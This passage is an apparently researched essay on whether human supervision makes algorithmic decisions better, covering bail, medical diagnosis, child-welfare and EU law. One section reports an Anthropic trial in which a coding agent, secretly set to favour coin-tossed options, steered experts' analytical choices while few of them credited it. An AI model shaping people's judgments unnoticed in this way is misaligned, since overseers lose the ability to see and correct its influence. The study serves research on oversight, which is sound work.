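*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of a supervised algorithm in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings a judge either releases a defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail.

The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a defendant's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It scores the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines those scores with other information, including how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the assessment. They could also work out the recommendation for the other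 cases and compare it with the judge's unaided decisions.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and judge both chose signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Formula and judge both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Formula chose cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
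| Formula chose signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

When the judge saw the recommendation, agreement with it rose from about 70% to 75.5%. The judge still departed from it in roughly a quarter of cases, whereas the New York bail simulation assumed that judges would follow every recommendation. The judge demanded cash from about 25% of defendants in both groups, while the formula recommended it for about 36%.

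To find out whether the judge's decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with the missing outcomes that also complicated the New York study. They could see when the judge mistakenly released someone who then missed court, but not when the judge demanded cash from someone who would have turned up anyway.

Random selection solves this for the comparison between the two groups. Both groups contain about the same share of people who would turn up if released on a signature bond. If the judge releases more of those people in one group, the judge must have demanded cash from fewer of them:

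change in needless cash bail = −(change in released defendants who turned up)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, turned up | 600 | 620 |
| Signature bond, missed court | 150 | 160 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 220 |

With recommendations, the judge wrongly releases 10 more people but needlessly demands cash from 20 fewer, making 10 fewer mistakes in total. Calculating this difference doesn't require knowing how many of the 250 would have turned up.

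The method requires that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing might change their behaviour. It also assumes that a recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. This could fail if a judge learned from the formula's recommendations and applied the lesson to later cases that had none, which would make the two groups look more alike.

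The formula never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only estimate a range for its performance, from the worst to the best result consistent with the data. It can do better or worse than the judge only where the two disagree. When the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the outcome is on record. The outcome under a signature bond is unknown when the formula recommended one but the judge required cash, which happened in only 89 of the 943 cases the judge decided unaided. The same method works for any other algorithm whose recommendation in each case can be calculated.

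Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the overall error rate did not change. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the recommendations. The difference was statistically significant for missed court dates and new violent crime. The formula's main error was requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, although that is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

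These results seem to contradict the New York study, in which an algorithm clearly outperformed judges, but the two algorithms were very different. New York's was a large set of decision trees trained on hundreds of thousands of cases, while Dane County's is a simple scoring system that reflects the county's own tolerance of risk. Counting needless bail and missed court dates as equally bad also puts a cautious formula at a disadvantage. The method allows for different weights, and someone who cared much more about missed court dates would judge the formula less harshly. The figures are interim results from one county.

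The trial offers only mixed support for Green's argument. The judge often overruled a formula that would have done worse alone, so in that sense the oversight worked. But the county's decisions were no better than they would have been without the formula, and comparing the judge with the formula could not have shown this.

### What happens on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 measurements from more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that does not generate text or images. To combine results from different tasks, they expressed each one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

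| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.64 means that the average person with AI outperforms about 74% of people working alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the similar pattern is unlikely to be specific to one set of experiments or one generation of technology.

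A small part of the shortfall may be statistical. The measured averages for people alone and AI alone are both partly luck, so choosing the higher one makes the benchmark slightly too high. The gain over unaided people may also be somewhat inflated. In the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that small experiments reported larger gains than big ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

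The 2024 analysis compared people working with AI against whichever was better alone. Pairing helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. That fits the arithmetic above, since a stronger algorithm leaves a supervisor fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil. In the 2026 results, people gained most over working alone when the AI was better than they were. When people were better, using the AI no longer gave them a clear advantage, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding that pairing helps in those cases.

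The newer experiments also suggest that people do better with AI when they and the AI handle different parts of the task, and that they gain more when the AI explains its output. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments that divide up the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

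A supervisor can lose accuracy by distrusting an algorithm that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, though it also flagged some moderate ones. Working alone, the cardiologists misdiagnosed severe cases 20.6% of the time, and with the AI's help they did only slightly better. Most of the errors involved patients whose pressure difference across the valve was lower than is typical of severe disease, and the cardiologists kept making these errors even when they could see the AI's correct assessment.

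They did read the scans faster and more consistently with the AI. An evaluator who measured only speed and consistency would have reported a clear success.

The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgment should have led one to reject it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It lists heavy workloads, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system as factors that make automation bias more likely.

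*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a very large effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
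|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the numbers do not measure how often this happens with a real product.

New errors can also go unnoticed when results improve overall. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors classified deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, they made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But in 33 of 800 readings, a junior doctor who had been right without AI was wrong with it. Most of these cases were on the border between two categories, where the reports were often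 ambiguous. If such cases were concentrated in one group of patients, AI help could widen a gap between groups.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An AI system can deteriorate in use, for example when a hospital changes its equipment or begins to see different patients. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether supervisors would notice.

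The researchers recruited 48 participants in Germany, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

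Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to answer first and could then revise. Psychologists call answering first "cognitive forcing", and many people recommend it to counter anchoring. Anchoring could also affect officials who see a consultation tool's labels before forming a view.

In the first block, participants were right about 81% of the time, less often than the AI alone. As the AI got worse, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. By the last block, in which the AI was always wrong, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. Because there were only two possible answers, they overruled the AI in 58% of cases and followed it in the other 42%.

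Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, participants who had done so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the session, so some people must have had the right answer, seen the AI's wrong one and switched. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because they had heard that it was 96% accurate.

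Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

The experiment was an artificial test of one skill. The AI's performance collapsed within 40 recordings, faster and more completely than in most real failures, and nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. Experience made no difference to the results, but only 11 participants were senior enough to count as experienced doctors. Participants had no access to the patient or to other test results. On the other hand, unlike doctors on a ward, they were not tired, busy or responsible for anything else.

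Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. Under the first, a person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they do no worse than unaided people. Participants failed to meet the first definition when the AI was reliable and the second when it was unreliable. An organisation that tests its supervised algorithm only while the algorithm is working well would miss the second failure.

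### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

The heart sounds had right answers, but professionals also choose between reasonable options, and then a supervisor has no error to catch. According to *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. An agent is software that carries out a task over many steps.

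In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption in a randomised trial. They asked 50 specialists in measuring cause and effect to use Anthropic's coding agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped farms and then recommend expanding or ending it.

According to *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to choose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use, which farms to include, and whether large farms should count for more than small ones. For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which option an analyst's agent would favour, but the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten,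 ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts took the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This means an agent's support made an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

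The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But its randomly chosen preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier choices. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would have had little chance of noticing that influence.

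Asking the analysts would not have revealed much either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. Some analysts may have found its arguments convincing, and others may have seen little point in arguing over a close call. An agent not told to take a side might also have less influence. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect of 72 points is too large to be explained by flexible analysis.

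The agent may have improved other parts of the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. IT之家 does not say whether people were randomly assigned to work without AI, so the differences may partly reflect who those people were. If the figures hold up, they support deploying the agent to improve quality and save time, but they do not justify telling the cooperative's board that its analyst had made the judgment calls independently.

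### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. Since 2016, they have had a risk score that software calculates from the county's records. For some time, a technical fault gave the software wrong inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

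De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores that the screeners saw. The screeners had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

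This study has an advantage over a laboratory test because it covers real decisions by people doing their usual job. But the fault did not affect calls at random, and the screeners' resistance to wrong scores does not prove that they decided better with the tool than they would have without it. The study does contradict any general claim that people cannot tell when an algorithm is wrong.

### Why supervisors catch errors in some settings

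Access to other information is probably the most important difference. The hotline staff had heard the call and could look up a family's history, so they could notice a score that did not fit the facts. The people classifying heart sounds had only a recording, two pictures of it and a few details about the patient to consult when they disagreed with the AI.

Supervisors' expectations may matter as well. The heart-sound participants heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Telling staff that their software is accurate may make them worse supervisors, but neither experiment included a group that heard nothing about accuracy or saw no run of correct answers.

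The kind of error probably matters too, with supervisors better at catching gross malfunctions than subtle ones. A faulty input can produce a plainly implausible score, but a borderline case that the software puts in the neighbouring category looks reasonable, and so does an argument for one of two defensible methods. Still, many participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice an AI that was always wrong, so it would be risky to rely on supervisors to catch even gross malfunctions.

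None of this lets an organisation predict how well its own staff will supervise an algorithm. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a consultant's commentary on the heart-sound trial, suggests slipping known errors into the cases that reviewers check and counting how many they catch. This is cheap and could continue after deployment, when reviewers may have grown used to software that is usually right. But it measures only how often people accept wrong answers. The cardiologists' problem was overruling right ones, and to detect that, an organisation would also have to count how many of its reviewers' corrections made the answer worse.

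## The view that beating unaided people is not enough

Critics can accept a test showing that an algorithm and its supervisors together make fewer mistakes than unaided people, and still oppose deployment. Some point to options the test left out. Others say that both methods fall below an acceptable standard, that people have a right to more than an accurate decision, or that nobody should be making the decision this way.

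### Options that the comparison leaves out

In the earlier example, an unaided person got 20 of 100 cases wrong, and a supervised algorithm of middling quality got 16 wrong. Now suppose the organisation instead asks two people to judge every case separately and a third to settle disagreements. Each case has two possible answers, all three people are wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first two people are then both wrong in 4 cases and disagree in 32, and the third settles 20% of those disagreements wrongly:

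errors = 4 + (0.2 × 32) = 10.4

Double review beats the supervised algorithm here, although it takes 2.32 human judgments per case instead of one. Colleagues with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. But an organisation that compared its algorithm only with one unaided person would not discover that double review performs better.

Sometimes it is better to try to prevent a bad outcome than to predict it. The New York bail study tested how well an algorithm could identify defendants who would miss court. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that courts can reduce missed appearances simply by reminding defendants of their court dates. Comparing judges' predictions with an algorithm's leaves out this option.

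Checklists and short formulas are another possibility. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk for US courts, had access to 137 pieces of information about each person. Wang and colleagues cite research reporting that a simple model using two of them did nearly as well. Although a two-item formula is still an algorithm, a defendant can check its arithmetic.

Organisations can also make decisions by category or by chance. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave priority to groups such as healthcare workers and older people, rather than ranking individuals by predicted risk of death. The public could understand and debate these categories, and people could estimate when their turn would come. For university places or research grants, a partial lottery would choose at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues accept that a lottery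 may be unsuitable for bail, where equal treatment matters more.

But critics can always imagine a better option, and one that nobody will pay for does not help the people waiting for a decision. Wang and colleagues concede that none of their alternatives is easy to implement, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, shares its flaws or causes other serious harm. Some of the options are also compatible, since a court can both send reminders and use an algorithm.

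The objection is strongest when the comparison leaves out an option that is cheap and supported by evidence, such as court reminders, but it is weak when the omitted option is a well-staffed office that no government intends to fund. In either case, a favourable comparison with unaided people shows only that the supervised algorithm is the better of those two options.

### When both methods fall short

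If a benefits office wrongly stops payments to 8 in every 100 eligible families when its staff work unaided, and to 6 in every 100 with a supervised algorithm, the algorithm reduces these errors by 25%. Someone who thinks the error rate should never exceed 1 in 100 will still find both methods unacceptable.

People do apply absolute standards like this. US transplant officials once considered allocating donated kidneys partly by how many years of life each patient would gain. According to Wang and colleagues, the proposal failed partly because the predictions were too inaccurate. In about 32% of pairs of patients, the model would predict a shorter survival for the one who lived longer.

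Another of their examples shows why a better overall result may not settle the matter. A group of economists proposed predicting which older Americans would die between one and twelve months after a hip or knee replacement, so that other patients could have the operations instead. The economists estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients would avert 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died:

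share who would have died = 10,512 / (10,512 + 38,533) ≈ 21%

Nearly four in five of the patients who lost their place would have survived the period. The economists can reply that the operations would go to patients with a better chance of benefiting, so the total benefit could still rise. They can also say that the model identifies people at higher risk, not people who are certain to die. Their critics doubt that a 21% risk of death justifies refusing someone an operation, even if the total benefit rises.

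Failing to meet an absolute standard is not a reason to keep a worse method, however. If the benefits office has to decide on payments and can't yet do better than 6 wrongful stops in 100, rejecting the algorithm means two more families in every 100 lose money they are entitled to. The standard gives the office a reason to spend more on the decisions, or to stop making some kinds of decision, such as cutting off payments before an investigation is complete.

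Critics may also worry that a small improvement will remove the pressure for a larger one. Wang and colleagues call hiring algorithms a "band-aid" for employers who receive hundreds of applications for each job and have no good way to choose between them. Institutions will not always behave this way. An office could, for example, adopt the better method for a fixed period and publish the error rate it has to reach by the end.

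### Reasons, appeals and someone responsible

In 2013 the Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. Wang and colleagues report on their project website that the algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to challenge them. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

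A low average error rate would not have helped these parents. A person affected by a decision needs to know whether their own case is one of the mistakes, and needs a way to correct it. Wang and colleagues say this requires an explanation of the decision, access to the data behind it, and a process for reviewing and correcting it. They add that providing all this for a complex model takes so much work that it undermines the promised savings. That is probably true of some systems, but people's decisions also need explanations and appeals, so only the extra work an algorithm requires counts against it.

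Supervision seems to make someone responsible, because a named official approves each decision. That responsibility means little unless the official can recognise a bad recommendation and feels free to reject it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan, and their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants had done in an earlier task. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

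The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed its advice as often as the others followed the AI that ignored gender and nationality. In later interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. The stakes in the experiment were small, and 13 volunteers can't represent a profession. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a signature as proof that someone has exercised judgment. Green worried that a person who signs off without exercising judgment mainly serves to take the blame.

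A supporter of deployment can accept all of this and require that decisions come with reasons, that people can appeal them, and that the supervisor has real authority. The argument then amounts to a set of conditions for using an algorithm, and is no reason to prefer unaided people who meet none of them.

### What EU law requires

European law already imposes some of these requirements. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a serious "decision based solely on automated processing". There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by other legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Zerilli,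 Knott and colleagues (2018) explain in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that a right to an explanation appears only in a non-binding part of the regulation.

None of these rights depends on how accurate the algorithm is. A lender that uses software alone to refuse a loan cannot avoid Article 22 by showing that the software outperforms its staff.

Adding a person to the process does not always exempt it from the EU's rules on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The UK now has its own rules on meaningful human involvement.

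The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, a change that AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes as a move away from a general ban on exclusively automated decisions. Early in 2026, the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text under discussion among member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come, so the existing article remained in force.

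Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, lending and access to public benefits. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

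These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. For systems built into products as safety components, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

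Neither article compares a supervised algorithm's performance with that of unaided people. Article 14 requires a developer to make effective oversight possible. It is easier to show that oversight is possible than that busy supervisors will provide it. Both articles also focus on decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Software that sorts replies to a public consultation probably falls outside them, since no reply leads to a decision about the person who sent it.

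### When the decision itself is the problem

Over 100 civil rights groups have called for deeper changes to American criminal justice, such as ending pre-trial detention altogether. People who hold that view think courts should not jail anyone before trial, so showing that an algorithm chooses whom to jail more accurately than judges do does not answer their objection.

Wang and colleagues criticise a method they call "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. A university does this if it admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades, but not if it applies a fixed test-score threshold or trains software to copy its admissions officers' past decisions.

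The researchers searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and the Allegheny County child-welfare tool. They identify seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not point to a good decision. High bail for a risky defendant can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The data may measure the wrong thing. One US health tool used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed.
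- The people in the training data may differ from those the tool goes on to judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Error rates can differ between groups in ways that no technical change will fix.
- People cannot effectively challenge the result.
- People change their behaviour to improve their scores.

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight tools. They argue that the public has accepted such tools because developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that a tool without these qualities lacks legitimacy. Because the flaws come from the method, new tools will probably share them. The researchers therefore want developers to prove that a tool avoids the flaws before anyone uses it, instead of leaving campaigners to prove harm afterwards.

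Algorithms sometimes perform worse than their developers claim. The health software company Epic said its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A 2021 study found a score of 0.63, and by then hundreds of US hospitals had installed the tool.

Much of the argument is less damaging, though, as a reply to a comparison with unaided people. Several of the flaws concern performance, and people share them. Judges also struggle to predict who will reoffend, and loan officers also rely on imperfect information. An agency that promises only that its tool will make fewer mistakes than its staff has kept its promise if the tool does so. The researchers also picked the eight tools for their impact, so the flaws may be less common among the other 39. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues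 (2024) say that the method fails "on its own terms", whereas the earlier draft called it "presumptively illegitimate".

Some of their objections would apply even to a tool that performed well. They imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model predicting each applicant's risk of an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licences. In the story, most of the safety gains disappear. Even if they had lasted, teenagers would still be unable to tell when they might qualify, and those turned down could not appeal effectively because they would not know what had counted against them. Where applicants lived and how much money their families had would also affect whether they could drive. An age limit treats some careful 15-year-olds unfairly, but everyone can understand it and plan around it.

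Wang and colleagues think these concerns matter more in some settings than in others. They expect more justification from a government than from a private firm, and more when people have no alternative or when the decision imposes a burden, such as detention. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them an advertisement needs little justification.

The two UK consultation tools fall outside the definition because they neither predict future events nor make decisions about individuals. Supervised tools can be borderline cases, since an official may treat a risk score as one factor among many. The researchers say their critique applies more strongly the closer a system comes to their definition. If officials nearly always follow the score, the system is close to that definition, whatever the organisation's policy.

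### What people say they would accept

Before building its consultation tool, the UK's Department for Transport asked the public about it. The department's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) describes three-hour workshops with 71 people in London, Newport and Glasgow. The research company that ran them also interviewed ten people who had recently replied to a consultation or written to government, and nine representatives of transport organisations. The participants discussed using AI to analyse consultation replies and to draft answers to letters from the public.

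Most were comfortable with AI analysing consultation replies. They expected software to handle large amounts of data well and did not expect a personal response to a consultation. They were more divided about AI drafting letters, because many doubted that it could respond with empathy to someone who was upset.

Many people were comfortable only if there was human oversight. They wanted a person to catch mistakes, and someone to answer for those that got through. Some worried that civil servants would become complacent and stop checking properly, while a few replied that checking was probably poor already.

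People mentioned speed most readily as a benefit, but they thought it worthless if the results were inaccurate. They cared more about getting a faster reply than about saving the department's time, and many suspected that "efficiency" was a polite word for job losses. In a separate poll by the same research company in June 2023, 67% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, and 13% expected the reverse.

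The report concludes that the public will probably hold an AI system to "a higher level of accountability than humans". On quality, however, participants wanted the technology to do the job at least as well as people, and some suggested testing this by running it alongside human analysts on the same replies. That comparison is central to the case for deployment, but participants also wanted a slow introduction, openness about when the department used AI, and perhaps a rule that people would handle the most complex cases.

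Several of the representatives of transport organisations doubted that analysis caused the delays in the government's responses, and blamed ministers who had received answers they did not like. Some thought that consultations relied too heavily on open questions, which suggests rewriting the questionnaire as an alternative to buying software. One representative, who put a lot of work into replies, said "the hope is that somebody will think about it", and could be disappointed even if a tool labelled those replies perfectly.

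Small workshops can bring out people's reasons, but they cannot show how common each opinion is. The participants also knew little about AI. None of the 64 who completed a survey beforehand felt they understood it very well. Most participants had never taken part in a consultation. Their comfort also partly reflected the department's own assurances about how it would manage the risks.

Attitudes may have shifted since then. In Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 hiring experiment, most applicants who made a choice picked the AI interviewer, though a human recruiter still decided on offers. The applicants were choosing only an interviewer, so their preference is consistent with the workshop participants' willingness to let software do the work as long as a person remained responsible for the outcome.

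### Is it a double standard?

Defenders of algorithms often reply that critics hold software to standards they have never applied to people. Zerilli and colleagues make this argument about transparency. They criticize, among others, a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee said that AI systems with a substantial impact on people's lives should not be deployed unless they can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of their decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks, whose calculations are very hard to interpret.

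People would often fail the same test. A judge can give reasons for a sentence but can't describe the mental process that led to it, and may have come up with the reasons afterwards. Appeals correct less of this than we might expect, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was telling the truth, and in many cases the losing side needs permission to appeal.

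Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give the kind of explanation we accept from people, which covers the main factors and how much they mattered. An insurer could tell a driver that they would have qualified for its cheapest policy if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night. The driver can check that claim and act on it, but a printout of the model's internal numbers would be useless to them.

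The charge of a double standard succeeds against anyone who insists on seeing inside an algorithm but accepts a short written reason from an official, or who rejects an algorithm for making any mistakes at all. It does not answer most of the arguments for expecting more than a win over unaided people, because those arguments can apply the same standard to people and software. Double review might be better than either method alone. A limit of 1 wrongful decision in 100 can rule out the caseworkers as well as the software. Courts and public bodies already owe people reasons and appeals in many cases, so requiring them when software is involved can simply extend the existing standard.

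Zerilli and colleagues also allow an exception. They think stricter rules for AI would probably be justified if it became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators should bring out the best the technology can offer. This is awkward for anyone who uses the double-standard reply to defend a very good algorithm, because regulators could reasonably ask more of it as it performs better.

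They consider several other reasons for treating machines more strictly, including that a single algorithm can affect millions of people and repeat its errors across all of them. They answer that a supreme court's rulings also affect everyone, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. This principle is sensible, but in practice it supports stricter rules for many algorithms, because far more is at stake in a national benefits system that replaces thousands of caseworkers than in the work of any one caseworker.

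Another objection is that nobody can punish an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues respond that punishment exists to discourage bad behaviour, and that machines have no temptations to resist. But the companies that sell algorithms and the agencies that buy them have incentives to save money and hide mistakes. Holding someone responsible also serves other purposes, such as getting compensation for the person harmed. The double-standard reply is weak here because an organisation can hold its staff responsible for their decisions, but has to work out who is responsible for the software's.

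In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but still thinks it should be more transparent. In his view, people's hidden mental processes are at least stable and similar from one person to the next. AI systems differ widely in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly, so their hidden processes may produce new kinds of error or discrimination. He adds that we should be just as wary of an equally unfamiliar kind of human, so the stricter standard is not a prejudice against machines.

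Hill probably overstates how alike people are, given how often trained professionals disagree about the same case. His examples range from racial discrimination to an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, and the second has little bearing on whether a council should use software to sort letters. But courts and employers have long experience of how people go wrong, and they have made rules about conflicts of interest, second opinions and appeals in response. They have less experience with any particular AI system, and the supplier may replace the model behind it before they gain much more. An organisation that relied on a comparison with unaided people would then need to repeat it with the new model.

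## Two UK government tools defended on these grounds

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. Officials or contractors have traditionally read the replies and counted how often each theme comes up. Two tools now do much of that work. The Incubator for AI, a software team inside government, developed Consult for use across departments. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool, or CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

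Officials defend both tools by comparing them with people. One said Consult "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent". After Consult helped with a review of the water industry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) called it "at least as accurate and reliable as humans" in a press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Department for Transport rates CAT's performance as "comparable to human experts". Both teams also report large time savings, and neither found its tool less accurate for the groups of people it checked.

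### Where people step in

Officials who analyse a consultation by hand read some replies, agree a list of themes, and then note which themes each reply mentions. Both tools follow the same order.

Consult first groups similar replies and drafts a long list of themes, then shortens it. Policy officials read the lists alongside example replies, and can merge, split, rename or add themes. A large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, then labels each reply with the themes that apply. Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures. According to the Incubator for AI, the officials involved were impressed with the draft themes but found settling the final list slow and tiring.

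CAT uses Google's Gemini language models throughout. It shuffles the replies, splits them into batches and has a model list the themes, then repeats this several times. Shuffling helps because a model may treat a reply differently depending on its position in a long document. Further model runs merge overlapping themes. CAT also drafts a list of "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy. Officials then read a random sample of replies, edit the list of themes, and write a comment justifying each one. To label the replies, CAT runs several models on each one and assigns a theme only if most of them agree.

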